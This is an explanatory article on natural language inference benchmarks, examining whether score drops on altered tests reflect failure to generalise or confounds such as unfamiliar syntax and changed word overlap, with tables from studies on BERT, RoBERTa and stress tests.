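# Why language models score lower on altered inference tests: separating unfamiliar syntax and changed word overlap from failure to generalise

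## What an inference test measures and what a lower score can mean

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise, which it must take as true, and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Contradiction and neutral are together called non-entailment. Researchers use the task to test language understanding, and they often alter the test sentences to see whether a model that scored high still does. Often its score drops. The usual conclusion is that the model has failed to generalise, meaning that what it learned works only on sentences like those in its training data, but an edit rarely changes only one thing about a sentence, and some of the other changes can also lower the score.

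### The task and its two main training sets

The photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" can illustrate all three labels. If it is true, "There are animals outdoors" must also be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true of the same scene (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be (contradiction). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used these sentences to instruct the crowdworkers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new sentence for each label. About 2,500 people produced 570,152 pairs this way. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the majority's choice became the official one. All five people, including the writer, agreed on 58% of those pairs.

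They disagree partly because "follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. It means roughly that an ordinary reader would draw the conclusion, and ordinary readers differ. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives the example of whether eating a burrito entails eating a sandwich. Most American speakers would say it doesn't, but pedants and regulators have argued that it does.

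Captions are also a narrow kind of English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) to cover a wider range. It contains 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The average premise has 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in 28% of MNLI's development pairs and fewer than 1% of SNLI's, and negation appears in 31% of MNLI's and 5% of SNLI's. A model trained only on SNLI therefore gets very little training on modal verbs and not much on negation.

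### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

In the standard set-up, called in-distribution testing, researchers train a model on one part of a corpus and score it on pairs held back from the same corpus. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training examples. It may be another corpus or a stress test, which someone has built or edited to expose a particular weakness. Researchers still use both kinds of test. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) describes training on MNLI, then testing in distribution on held-back MNLI pairs and out of distribution on SNLI and HANS. HANS is a stress test of 30,000 pairs designed to expose models that rely on words shared by the two sentences in a pair.

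Bowman and Dahl distinguish the task, a skill we want a model to show, from the benchmark, a specific set of sentences with a scoring rule. Nobody can prove in general that a benchmark measures the skill. A lower score on a new benchmark shows how the model did on that benchmark, and any conclusion about the skill needs a further argument.

MNLI includes a mild out-of-distribution test. Only five of its ten genres appear in the training data, so it has a "matched" test set covering those five and a "mismatched" test set covering the rest. The best baseline model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set, so the change of genre alone lowered its score by only 0.2 percentage points.

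Accuracy fell far more when the corpus changed. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six of the strongest models of the day on SNLI, MNLI or both, then tested them on a corpus they had not been trained on. The test corpora were SNLI, MNLI and SICK, a set of 9,840 pairs generated automatically from image and video descriptions. Accuracy fell in all thirty comparisons, by 3.6 to 33.7 points and by 24.9 on average. The table gives the range for each combination and the scores of BERT, the best of the six models, which was trained on large amounts of ordinary text before any NLI pairs.

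| Training data | New test data | Drop across six models (points) | BERT, in-distribution (%) | BERT, new test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | MNLI | 14.9 to 30.4 | 90.4 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 31.6 to 33.7 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 3.6 to 11.1 | 84.0 | 80.4 |
| MNLI | SICK | 19.0 to 29.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
| SNLI and MNLI | SICK | 31.1 to 33.0 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that the best models "fail to capture the semantics of NLI" in a way that would carry over to new situations. They also noticed that some of the SICK errors came from a difference in labelling conventions. In one SICK pair, the premise describes a young child running over fallen leaves and the hypothesis describes a young child lying on a gravel road. The official label is neutral, presumably because there could be two children. BERT, trained on SNLI, labelled the pair a contradiction,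 in line with SNLI's instructions, which treat running dogs and sitting pets as incompatible descriptions of one photo. Bowman and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2015, when their SNLI-trained model scored 46.7% on SICK and labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. They suspected the cause was a difference in how the two projects had presented the labelling task.

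A difference in labelling convention is a confound, meaning that it changed along with the property under test and could itself explain the lower score. It probably explains a good part of the drop in the SICK rows. It explains much less of the drop from SNLI to MNLI, because the writers for those two corpora worked from nearly the same instructions.

These results all come from old models, since BERT came out in 2018 and the other five are no newer. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers kept citing the failures of old models as limits of current ones. Bowman's example was a test of commonsense reasoning on which BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of much the same design, reached 96%. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) still cites the 2018 result to show that BERT has difficulty generalising. That is a fair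 claim about BERT, but the result isn't evidence about later models.

Larger models still show drops. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tuned such models on 128 examples, in a version of the task where guessing scores 50%. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 98.0% on SNLI, 84.1% on MNLI and 66.7% on HANS. The 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7%, no better than chance, on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. Shared words are misleading in both HANS and PAWS, but that doesn't explain every low score, because OLMo2 did worse still (60.7%) on SciTail, a set drawn from science questions. Both models are well behind the strongest systems of 2026.

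### Three readings of a drop

A label-preserving edit, which changes the pairs in an existing test but keeps every correct answer the same, is a simpler case than a change of corpus. If a model's score falls by twenty points after such an edit, the drop must have some other cause than the labelling convention, which has not changed.

A lower score on the altered test may mean that the model cannot make the inference, and that it scored well on the original test by relying on regularities peculiar to that corpus, which the alterations removed. People usually interpret a drop this way, and they are sometimes right.

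The edited sentences may instead have structures that were rare or absent in the training data, a problem called syntactic novelty. In that case, the model could draw the inference if the same content came in a more familiar form. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list an error in which the premise has a woman "playing a guitar which is electric" and the hypothesis has her playing an electric guitar. A model trained on MNLI answered neutral. The idea of an electric guitar is unlikely to have been the difficulty, and every word of the hypothesis except "an" occurs in the premise, so a shortage of shared words is not a good explanation either. The odd relative clause probably caused the error, though this is only one example from a small sample. Results on MNLI itself hint more broadly that such features do little harm when models have met them often in training. When Williams and colleagues trained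 models on it, accuracy on sentences with modals, negation, conditionals and similar features stayed within about three points of the overall average.

The remaining possibility is that a change in word overlap, the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, lowered the score. Overlap is a useful cue in the training data. Bowman and colleagues built a classifier for SNLI that used only how closely the two sentences matched and how they differed in length. It scored 50.4%, while always giving the most common label scores about 34%. Using overlap therefore helps a model fit such data, and the model may develop overlap bias, a tendency to answer entailment when all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, or reverse overlap bias, a tendency to answer non-entailment when few or none do.

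An edit can remove the cue of word overlap by adding new words to a hypothesis that still follows from the premise. It can also reverse the cue by reusing the premise's words in a hypothesis that doesn't follow. All the models in the 2015 SNLI experiments got one such pair wrong, with the premise "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and the hypothesis "A soup bowl prepares a woman". Bowman and colleagues attributed this error to an expectation that the two sentences would be parallel. Word overlap explains it just as well, since every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

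In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) named unfamiliar structure and changed word overlap as the two alternative explanations for the drops on earlier altered NLI tests. Neither necessarily contributes to every drop. Williams and colleagues found high overlap (above 37%) in 30% of MNLI pairs and 29% of SNLI pairs, so a general fall in overlap is not an obvious reason for the losses between those two corpora, though the link between overlap and label could still differ. There is much more reason to suspect both explanations with edited tests, because most ways of rewording a sentence change both structure and overlap.

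In an invented example, the premise is "The gardener watered the roses before lunch" and the hypothesis is "The gardener watered the roses". The hypothesis is an ordinary active clause, and all five of its words occur in the premise. The paraphrase "The roses were given water by the gardener" also follows from the premise, but it is passive, and only four of its eight words occur in the premise. If a model answers entailment to the original and neutral to the paraphrase, the wrong answer alone doesn't show why. The model may be unable to work out how the two sentences relate, it may have seen few passives in training, or it may have relied on matching words that the paraphrase removes.

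It is hard to change only one property of a sentence at a time. If the original is "The gardener watered the roses", the passive version, "The roses were watered by the gardener", keeps the verb and changes only the voice, yet overlap falls to five words in seven because the English passive adds "were" and "by". Changing the verb instead, as in "The gardener irrigated the roses", keeps the structure and lowers overlap to four words in five, but the correct answer then also depends on the meaning of "irrigated".

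### Lacking an ability and using it unreliably

One could object that a model which answers "entailment" because the words match has learned a rule about matching words. On this view, if the rule fails on new sentences, the model has failed to generalise, and calling overlap a confound excuses the defect the test was meant to find. The same objection could be made about sentence structure, since anyone who understands "an electric guitar" can understand "a guitar which is electric" without practice.

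The objection is correct about the model's behaviour, but it treats "failure to generalise" as one claim when the phrase can mean two things. It can mean that the model lacks an ability, so that nothing in it connects the gardener watering the roses with the roses getting water from the gardener. It can also mean that the model has the ability but doesn't use it reliably, because a cue such as word overlap outweighs it in some sentences. If overlap caused the drop in score, the model is unreliable in this sense, but there is not yet evidence that it lacks the ability.

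Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails the exam because of anxiety. It adds that researchers who study language models doubt that a good score shows competence, but seldom doubt that a bad score shows its absence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that a model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.

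*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states that a model's failure shows inability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the ability. When language models miscount the letters in "strawberry", for instance, the cause could be that they receive the word in chunks of several letters and have no direct access to individual letters, even if they can count. Similarly, a lower score on an edited NLI test doesn't show inability until researchers rule out unfamiliar structure and changed word overlap as explanations.

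The importance of the distinction depends on what one wants to know. A company that plans to check contracts with an NLI model can mostly ignore it, since a wrong answer does the same damage whatever its cause. But the distinction matters a great deal to someone who argues that a certain kind of model cannot represent who did what to whom.

A model may also get the gardener pair right only because all five words match, in which case its answer is no evidence of ability. Finding a confound removes an argument that the model lacks the ability, but doesn't show that the model has it. Showing that would take correct answers on pairs where overlap gives no help or points to the wrong label. If a model has the ability but uses it unreliably, it should get some versions of a pair right and others that need the same inference wrong, which is the pattern Zgreabăn and colleagues found.

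## Measuring word overlap and estimating how much of a drop it explains

The gardener paraphrase changed both the structure of the hypothesis and the number of words it shares with the premise. The change in shared words is easier to check because they can be counted. Once researchers know how often a model is right at each level of overlap, they can estimate what it would score on an altered test if only overlap mattered, and compare that estimate with its actual score.

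### Counting shared words

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write word overlap as a formula:

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

Here h is the set of words in the hypothesis, p is the set in the premise, h ∩ p is the set in both, and the bars mean the number of words. The value runs from 0, when the sentences share no words, to 1, when every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A woman in a blue shirt and green hat looks up at the camera" and the hypothesis is "A woman wearing a blue shirt and green hat looks at the camera". Only "wearing" is missing from the premise, so the overlap is 12/13, or 0.92. In another pair, the premise "A couple sits in the grass" entails the hypothesis "People are outside" with an overlap of 0.

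The formula doesn't settle what counts as a shared word, which matters a lot in short sentences. Another SNLI premise, "Several young people sit at a table playing poker", entails "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". The word "a" occurs once in the premise and twice in the hypothesis, and "playing" in the premise becomes "play". The overlap of this one pair depends on the rule for such cases:

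| Counting rule | Shared words / hypothesis words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Count every occurrence | 2/14 | 0.14 |
| Let each premise word match only once | 1/14 | 0.07 |
| Count a repeated hypothesis word once | 1/13 | 0.08 |
| Leave out function words | 0/9 | 0 |
| Count every occurrence and match inflected forms | 3/14 | 0.21 |

Rajaee and colleagues give 1/14, which fits the rule that each premise word can match only once. But they also list "The young man is giving the old man a hug" as having full overlap with a premise that contains "man" only once. Under the same rule, its overlap would be 9/10. This difference matters because BERT's accuracy at full overlap is very different from its accuracy just below it.

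None of these rules is right for every purpose. Leaving out function words keeps two unrelated sentences from getting a moderate overlap just because both contain "a" and "is". But it also removes words like "by", which shows who did what in a passive sentence. When comparing two tests, using the same rule for both matters most.

Some researchers use other measures, and their values aren't comparable with these. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sentences, so it falls when the premise is long. The original gardener pair has an overlap of 1 but a Jaccard index of 4/6, because the premise also contains "before" and "lunch". *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) approximates overlap with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other. Large language models tended to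 do worse on the datasets with larger distances, but those datasets also tended to have longer sentences, which usually need more edits even when the proportion of shared words is the same.

### Why models learn the cue

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and non-entailment in 261. A model that always answers entailment at full overlap is therefore right on 89% of these pairs without using word order.

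Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit those by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule. That leaves 128 pairs like "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

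The counting rule probably matters here too. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 full-overlap non-entailments in MNLI, and Rajaee and colleagues found 782 in a subset of about 66,000 pairs. A looser rule would presumably also count more entailments, so the 89% may still be roughly right. By any of these counts, these non-entailments are a tiny part of the 393,000 training pairs.

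Non-entailment pairs with high word overlap have a large effect on a model's accuracy. Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them before training, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS, where every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, fell towards chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop.

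Even partial overlap helps predict the label. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, report an average Jaccard index of 0.33 for entailments in MNLI and 0.22 for non-entailments. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a small classifier mainly on which hypothesis words occur in the premise, with a few extra features such as negation and length. It scored 65.4% on MNLI and 76.7% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. Those scores overstate how well overlap alone predicts the label, because the classifier also received numerical representations of the words' meanings, though it had no information about word order.

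Some of the link between overlap and entailment is legitimate. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the doctor". If "actor" in the hypothesis is changed to "teacher", the pair becomes neutral. The label stays the same only if the new word means much the same as the old one, and most words don't. In their terms, overlap has a high probability of necessity for entailment, meaning that changing it would probably change the label. Its probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding it to a pair would produce the label, is lower. Even a perfect model would therefore answer entailment more often when overlap is high. A model is at fault when it relies on overlap and ignores whatever else decides the answer, such as who paid whom.

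### Accuracy from full overlap to none

Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but learned from about ten times as much ordinary text. To see how overlap affects accuracy, they tested both models on all of SNLI, sorted into seven bins by overlap. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, in percent.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
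|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

At full overlap, BERT gets nearly every entailment right but only 13.3% of the non-entailments, which is the familiar overlap bias. The abrupt end of this bias is surprising. One new word in a short hypothesis is enough to move a pair into the next bin down, where BERT gets 83.0% of the non-entailments right.

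The 13.3% figure may slightly understate accuracy. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in its rarer groups. If a crowdworker mislabelled an obvious full-overlap entailment, the pair would fall in this bin and a correct answer would count as an error. The same BERT models averaged 29.3% on the non-entailments in HANS, which also have full overlap but get their labels from templates. That is still far below chance for a choice between two answers, so label noise can't fully explain the low accuracy.

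Further down the table, as overlap falls, accuracy falls on entailments and rises on non-entailments. Below an overlap of 0.2, BERT scores 55.5% on entailments and 96.7% on non-entailments. Rajaee and colleagues named this the reverse bias. It covers much more of the overlap range than the original bias and is weaker in RoBERTa.

Reverse overlap bias is probably the bigger worry for altered tests, because rewording a hypothesis or appending an irrelevant phrase to it usually lowers overlap. The gardener paraphrase, for example, lowered overlap from 1 to 0.5. BERT gets 99.7% of entailments right at full overlap but only 74.2% when overlap is between 0.4 and 0.6, so we should expect more errors on paraphrases like this one from their overlap alone.

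### Where the bias comes from and whether training removes it

Both biases could come from the ordinary text BERT is trained on before any NLI pairs. To check, Rajaee and colleagues first tested BERT without NLI training. They placed a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the missing word. BERT showed little bias, scoring 57.5% on the entailments in HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailments. But it was also poor at the task, scoring 42.0% on MNLI, where guessing scores about a third.

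They then trained it on a few MNLI examples. With 16 per label, accuracy on HANS rose to 73.2% for entailments and fell to 34.4% for non-entailments. With 32 per label, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%, while accuracy on MNLI was still only 46.9%. So BERT learned to answer entailment at full overlap well before it learned the task. Training on all of MNLI raises the non-entailment score back to 29.3%, perhaps because the full set contains a few hundred exceptions to the overlap pattern that a small sample mostly misses.

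Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, had already seen the same thing in a larger version of RoBERTa. Their case is more convincing because that model already had some ability that training could reduce. Before NLI training, it scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After training on 512 examples per label, its MNLI score rose to 84.3%, but its HANS score dropped to 54.8%. When they added a penalty for moving the model's weights far from their original values, the model kept more of its earlier HANS performance, scoring 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI.

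Rajaee and colleagues tried to prevent the bias by drawing each label's examples evenly from four ranges of overlap. With 512 examples per label, BERT got 15.8% of the HANS non-entailments right instead of 0.1%, but the results varied widely from run to run. With 16 per label, the balanced sample gave worse results than the ordinary one.

They also tested three methods for making fully trained models rely less on such cues. The simplest, long-tuning, extends training from three passes through the data to 20. The forgettable-examples method, developed by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, gives the main model extra training on the pairs that a model that ignores word order never learns, or learns and then forgets. Product of experts combines the main model's predictions with those of a weak model during training, so that the main model learns little from pairs the weak one already labels confidently.

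On the HANS non-entailments, long-tuning raised BERT's score from 29.3% to 32.6%, forgettable examples raised it to 55.9%, and product of experts raised it to 62.2%. But product of experts also lowered BERT's accuracy on the HANS entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%, which suggests that some of its gain came from answering entailment less often overall.

Rajaee and colleagues tested the treated models on the SNLI bins and found that almost all the improvement was on non-entailments with full overlap. On entailments with low overlap, the models did about as badly as before. A model whose developers call it debiased because its HANS score improved can therefore still lose points on a paraphrased test if paraphrasing reduces word overlap.

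Rajaee and colleagues also removed 782 full-overlap non-entailments from the forgettable examples, and the HANS score fell only slightly (from 73.8% to 71.7% for BERT). They took this as evidence against the view that models become more robust because of such exceptions. It doesn't really contradict Tu and colleagues, though, because BERT had already trained on all of MNLI, including the exceptions, before the extra round of training that left them out.

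### Predicting the score from overlap

With accuracy figures for each bin, it is possible to estimate how much of a drop goes with a change in overlap. The method is called reweighting. One takes the model's accuracy in each bin on the original test, multiplies it by the share of the new test that falls in that bin, and adds up the results:

expected accuracy = Σ (share of new test in bin b × original accuracy in bin b)

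The sum should treat entailment and non-entailment separately, since overlap affects them in opposite directions. The change in overlap predicts the part of the drop between the original score and the expected score. Any difference between the expected and observed scores needs another explanation.

This example uses invented tests but BERT's real accuracies on SNLI. Half the items are entailments and half are non-entailments. On the original test, each class is split evenly between the 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8 bins. After rewording, each is split evenly between the 0.2 to 0.4 bin and the bin below it, leaving out pairs with no shared words.

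| | Original accuracy (%) | Expected accuracy after rewording (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (74.2 + 85.2) / 2 = 79.7 | (64.5 + 55.5) / 2 = 60.0 | −19.7 |
| Non-entailment | (91.9 + 86.2) / 2 = 89.05 | (95.1 + 96.7) / 2 = 95.9 | +6.9 |
| Both together | 84.4 | 78.0 | −6.4 |

If BERT's score on the reworded test had fallen by 20 points overall, the change in overlap would predict about a third of that drop. The overall figure alone would hide most of the effect, because a gain on non-entailments partly offsets a loss of nearly 20 points on entailments. A test made up entirely of paraphrased entailments would have no such gain to offset the loss.

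The estimate also depends on the model, so BERT's bin accuracies can't be used to explain another model's drop. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives a loss of 15.1 points on entailments, a gain of 7.6 on non-entailments and an overall loss of 3.8.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) applied reweighting to real drops in score. They used SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They collected new questions in nearly the same way on passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, and ran more than 100 existing models on them. They measured performance with F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The models' average score fell by 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. People's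 scores fell by at most 3.0 points, so the new questions weren't simply much harder for everyone.

Miller and colleagues checked whether models scored lower on the new tests because those tests contained more questions of the kinds models already found difficult. They first looked at syntactic divergence, which is how far the grammatical structure of the question differs from that of the sentence containing the answer. They took each model's SQuAD score at each level of divergence and reweighted these scores to match the mix of levels in the Reddit questions. This predicted a loss of 1.9 points, while the observed loss was 14.0. Reweighting by type of answer, such as a person or a number, predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, and reweighting by the type of reasoning involved predicted almost none.

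This is good evidence that a different mix of divergence levels was not the main cause, but it is weaker evidence about syntactic novelty. Reweighting adjusts only for the property measured, which here is how much two sentences differ from each other. A question and its answer sentence can match closely even when both have a structure that the model rarely met in training.

### Why a bin's accuracy is not the effect of the cue alone

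Reweighting assumes that the new items in a bin are about as difficult for the model as the old ones. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses the general problem that a score can fall either because the mix of inputs changes or because the model does worse on inputs of the same kind. Separating the two requires comparing the old and new data on the range of inputs they share. If the original test has no full-overlap non-entailments, for instance, its results can't be used to predict how the model will do on a new test full of them.

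Wide bins can cause a similar problem even when the ranges seem to match. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with the MNLI pairs whose overlap is above 0.8. BERT got 82.5% of the MNLI non-entailments right but only 12.9% of those in HANS. They concluded that unfamiliar features in HANS, such as its passives, could explain some of the difference. They may be right, but their MNLI group mixes full and nearly full overlap, while HANS has only full overlap. In SNLI, BERT's accuracy falls from 83.0% to 13.3% between nearly full and full overlap, on captions that weren't designed to be grammatically unusual. For BERT, at least, the comparison can't separate the effect of unfamiliar structure from the effect of full overlap.

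Test designers sometimes filter out pairs whose labels can be guessed from surface cues. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEA-NLI* for a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures. They prompted GPT-5.2, which wrote the pairs, to avoid high overlap between a premise and a hypothesis it entails. They then rejected any pair that either a simple classifier using word counts or an older NLI model labelled correctly. Only 2.07% of the 23,712 candidates passed the first round. A filter this strict can reverse a cue instead of just removing it, because it is most likely to reject pairs where the cue points to the right label. A low score on the remaining pairs could then come partly from misleading cues and partly from missing knowledge.

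The most serious difficulty with reweighting is that low-overlap entailments may be harder for reasons other than overlap. Inferring "People are outside" from "A couple sits in the grass" requires the knowledge that a couple are people and that grass is normally outdoors. The pair about the woman in the green hat requires only that someone in a blue shirt is wearing it. A model with no overlap bias could therefore still do worse on the first pair. Low-overlap non-entailments, however, are often easy. In one SNLI example, the premise has a woman sitting in a flowering tree with a white bird, and the hypothesis has her beating two eggs for her husband's breakfast.

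These differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern as reverse overlap bias, with lower accuracy on entailments and higher accuracy on non-entailments as overlap falls. So the 19.7-point loss in the example probably overestimates the cue's own effect. Reweighting is therefore better for ruling overlap out than for confirming its role. If it predicts only 2 points of a 14-point drop, even with the extra difficulty included, overlap is unlikely to be the main cause. If it predicts all 14, the model may be relying on shared words, or it may lack the knowledge needed to connect different ones. To tell which, researchers have to change a pair's overlap without changing the inference.

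## Using the type of error to find what the test changed

Adding words that are true in any situation changes a pair's word overlap without changing the inference. If "The country's history has been turbulent" follows from a premise, it still follows with "and true is true" on the end. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built three stress tests on this principle and three by other means in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They also looked at which wrong labels the models gave, which helps narrow down the cause of a drop in score.

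A false neutral is a pair that a model wrongly labels neutral. False entailments and false contradictions are defined the same way. A model that relies on word overlap should give more false neutrals when an edit lowers overlap, and more false entailments on a test where non-entailed hypotheses share most of their words with the premise. A model that links the word "not" with contradiction should give false contradictions when someone adds an irrelevant "not".

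### Six tests and their scores

Naik and colleagues studied the best sentence encoder for MNLI at the time, a model that turns each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and then compares the two lists. They read 100 of its errors on the matched set and sorted them by apparent cause. They attributed 29 to word overlap, 13 to negation, 5 to antonyms and 4 to numbers, and found no obvious cause for 26. Then they wrote programs to generate large tests for six of the problems.

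The antonym test pairs a sentence from MNLI with a copy in which one word is replaced by its opposite, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Every pair is labelled a contradiction, but a swap doesn't always produce one, so three people checked 100 pairs. At least two of them agreed with the label on 86.

The number test takes its premises from algebra problems. For example, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" entails the same sentence with "less than 750" in place of "350". Swapping the premise and hypothesis makes a neutral pair, because someone with less than 750 pounds may not have 350. To make contradictions, the program changes a number or puts "less than" or "more than" before an unchanged one. At least two of three checkers agreed with 91% of the labels, and they found 98% of the pairs trivial for a person.

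The other four tests edit existing MNLI pairs and keep their labels:

- The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- The length test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- The spelling test puts one typing error into the hypothesis.

The added phrases are odd, but they don't seem to confuse people much. Annotators chose the official label for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs.

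The table gives accuracy in percent, using the matched version of each test where there is one. The first three models date from 2017. Naik and colleagues read the errors of the stacked encoder. The gated ensemble combines several encoders, and the BiLSTM is a simple baseline that processes each sentence in both directions. The figures for the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa come from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020).

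| Test | Stacked encoder | Gated ensemble | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited MNLI | 74.2 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Antonyms | 15.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Numbers | 21.2 | 30.3 | 31.3 | 56.8 | 64.9 |
| Word overlap | 47.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Negation | 39.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 59.0 |
| Length | 48.2 | 63.7 | 49.7 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| Spelling | 51.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 79.5 | 85.3 |

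### What the added phrases do to overlap

The names of these tests are a poor guide to what they change. In one pair, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent". If we split off the possessive and count every token, the hypothesis has seven tokens, of which "country", "history", "has" and "turbulent" occur in the premise. The edits change the overlap as follows:

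| Version of the pair | Shared tokens / hypothesis tokens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| Word overlap test | 4/11 | 0.36 |
| Negation test | 4/12 | 0.33 |
| Length test | 4/7 | 0.57 |

The test called "word overlap" lowers overlap. Its name comes from the error analysis, which used the same heading for errors on unrelated sentences that share many words and errors on entailments that share few. The test covers only the errors that come with low overlap. Someone who knew only its name might take a low score to mean that the model predicts entailment whenever the words match, which is close to the opposite of what the test can show.

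The length test doesn't lower overlap, because it leaves the hypothesis unchanged. Naik and colleagues describe it as reducing the similarity between the sentences, which is true for measures that also count the premise's words. The Jaccard index, for example, falls from 4/13 to 4/16 in this pair.

### More false neutrals, even with an added "not"

False neutrals made up 32.9% of the gated ensemble's errors on unedited MNLI and 84.7% on the word overlap test. Naik and colleagues concluded that models treat shared words as a strong sign of entailment and predict neutral without that sign. Reverse overlap bias would produce these errors, and it also lowers BERT's accuracy on low-overlap entailments in SNLI.

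A share of errors can be misleading, since it also rises when other errors become rarer. Multiplying each share by the model's error rate gives the percentage of all pairs that a model got wrong in each way:

| Model | False neutrals, unedited | False neutrals, word overlap test | Other errors, unedited | Other errors, word overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder | 9 | 23 | 17 | 30 |
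| Gated ensemble | 9 | 35 | 18 | 6 |
| RiverCorners | 11 | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| InferSent | 10 | 43 | 19 | 7 |
| BiLSTM | 11 | 36 | 18 | 7 |
| Bag of words | 12 | 35 | 24 | 12 |

In five of the six models, false neutrals at least doubled while other errors became rarer. The phrase pushed these models' answers towards neutral, as the overlap explanation predicts, rather than simply making them more erratic. In the sixth model, the stacked encoder, other errors rose by 13 points, about as much as false neutrals. Lower overlap doesn't obviously explain the extra false entailments and contradictions, so the phrase probably disrupted that model in some other way too.

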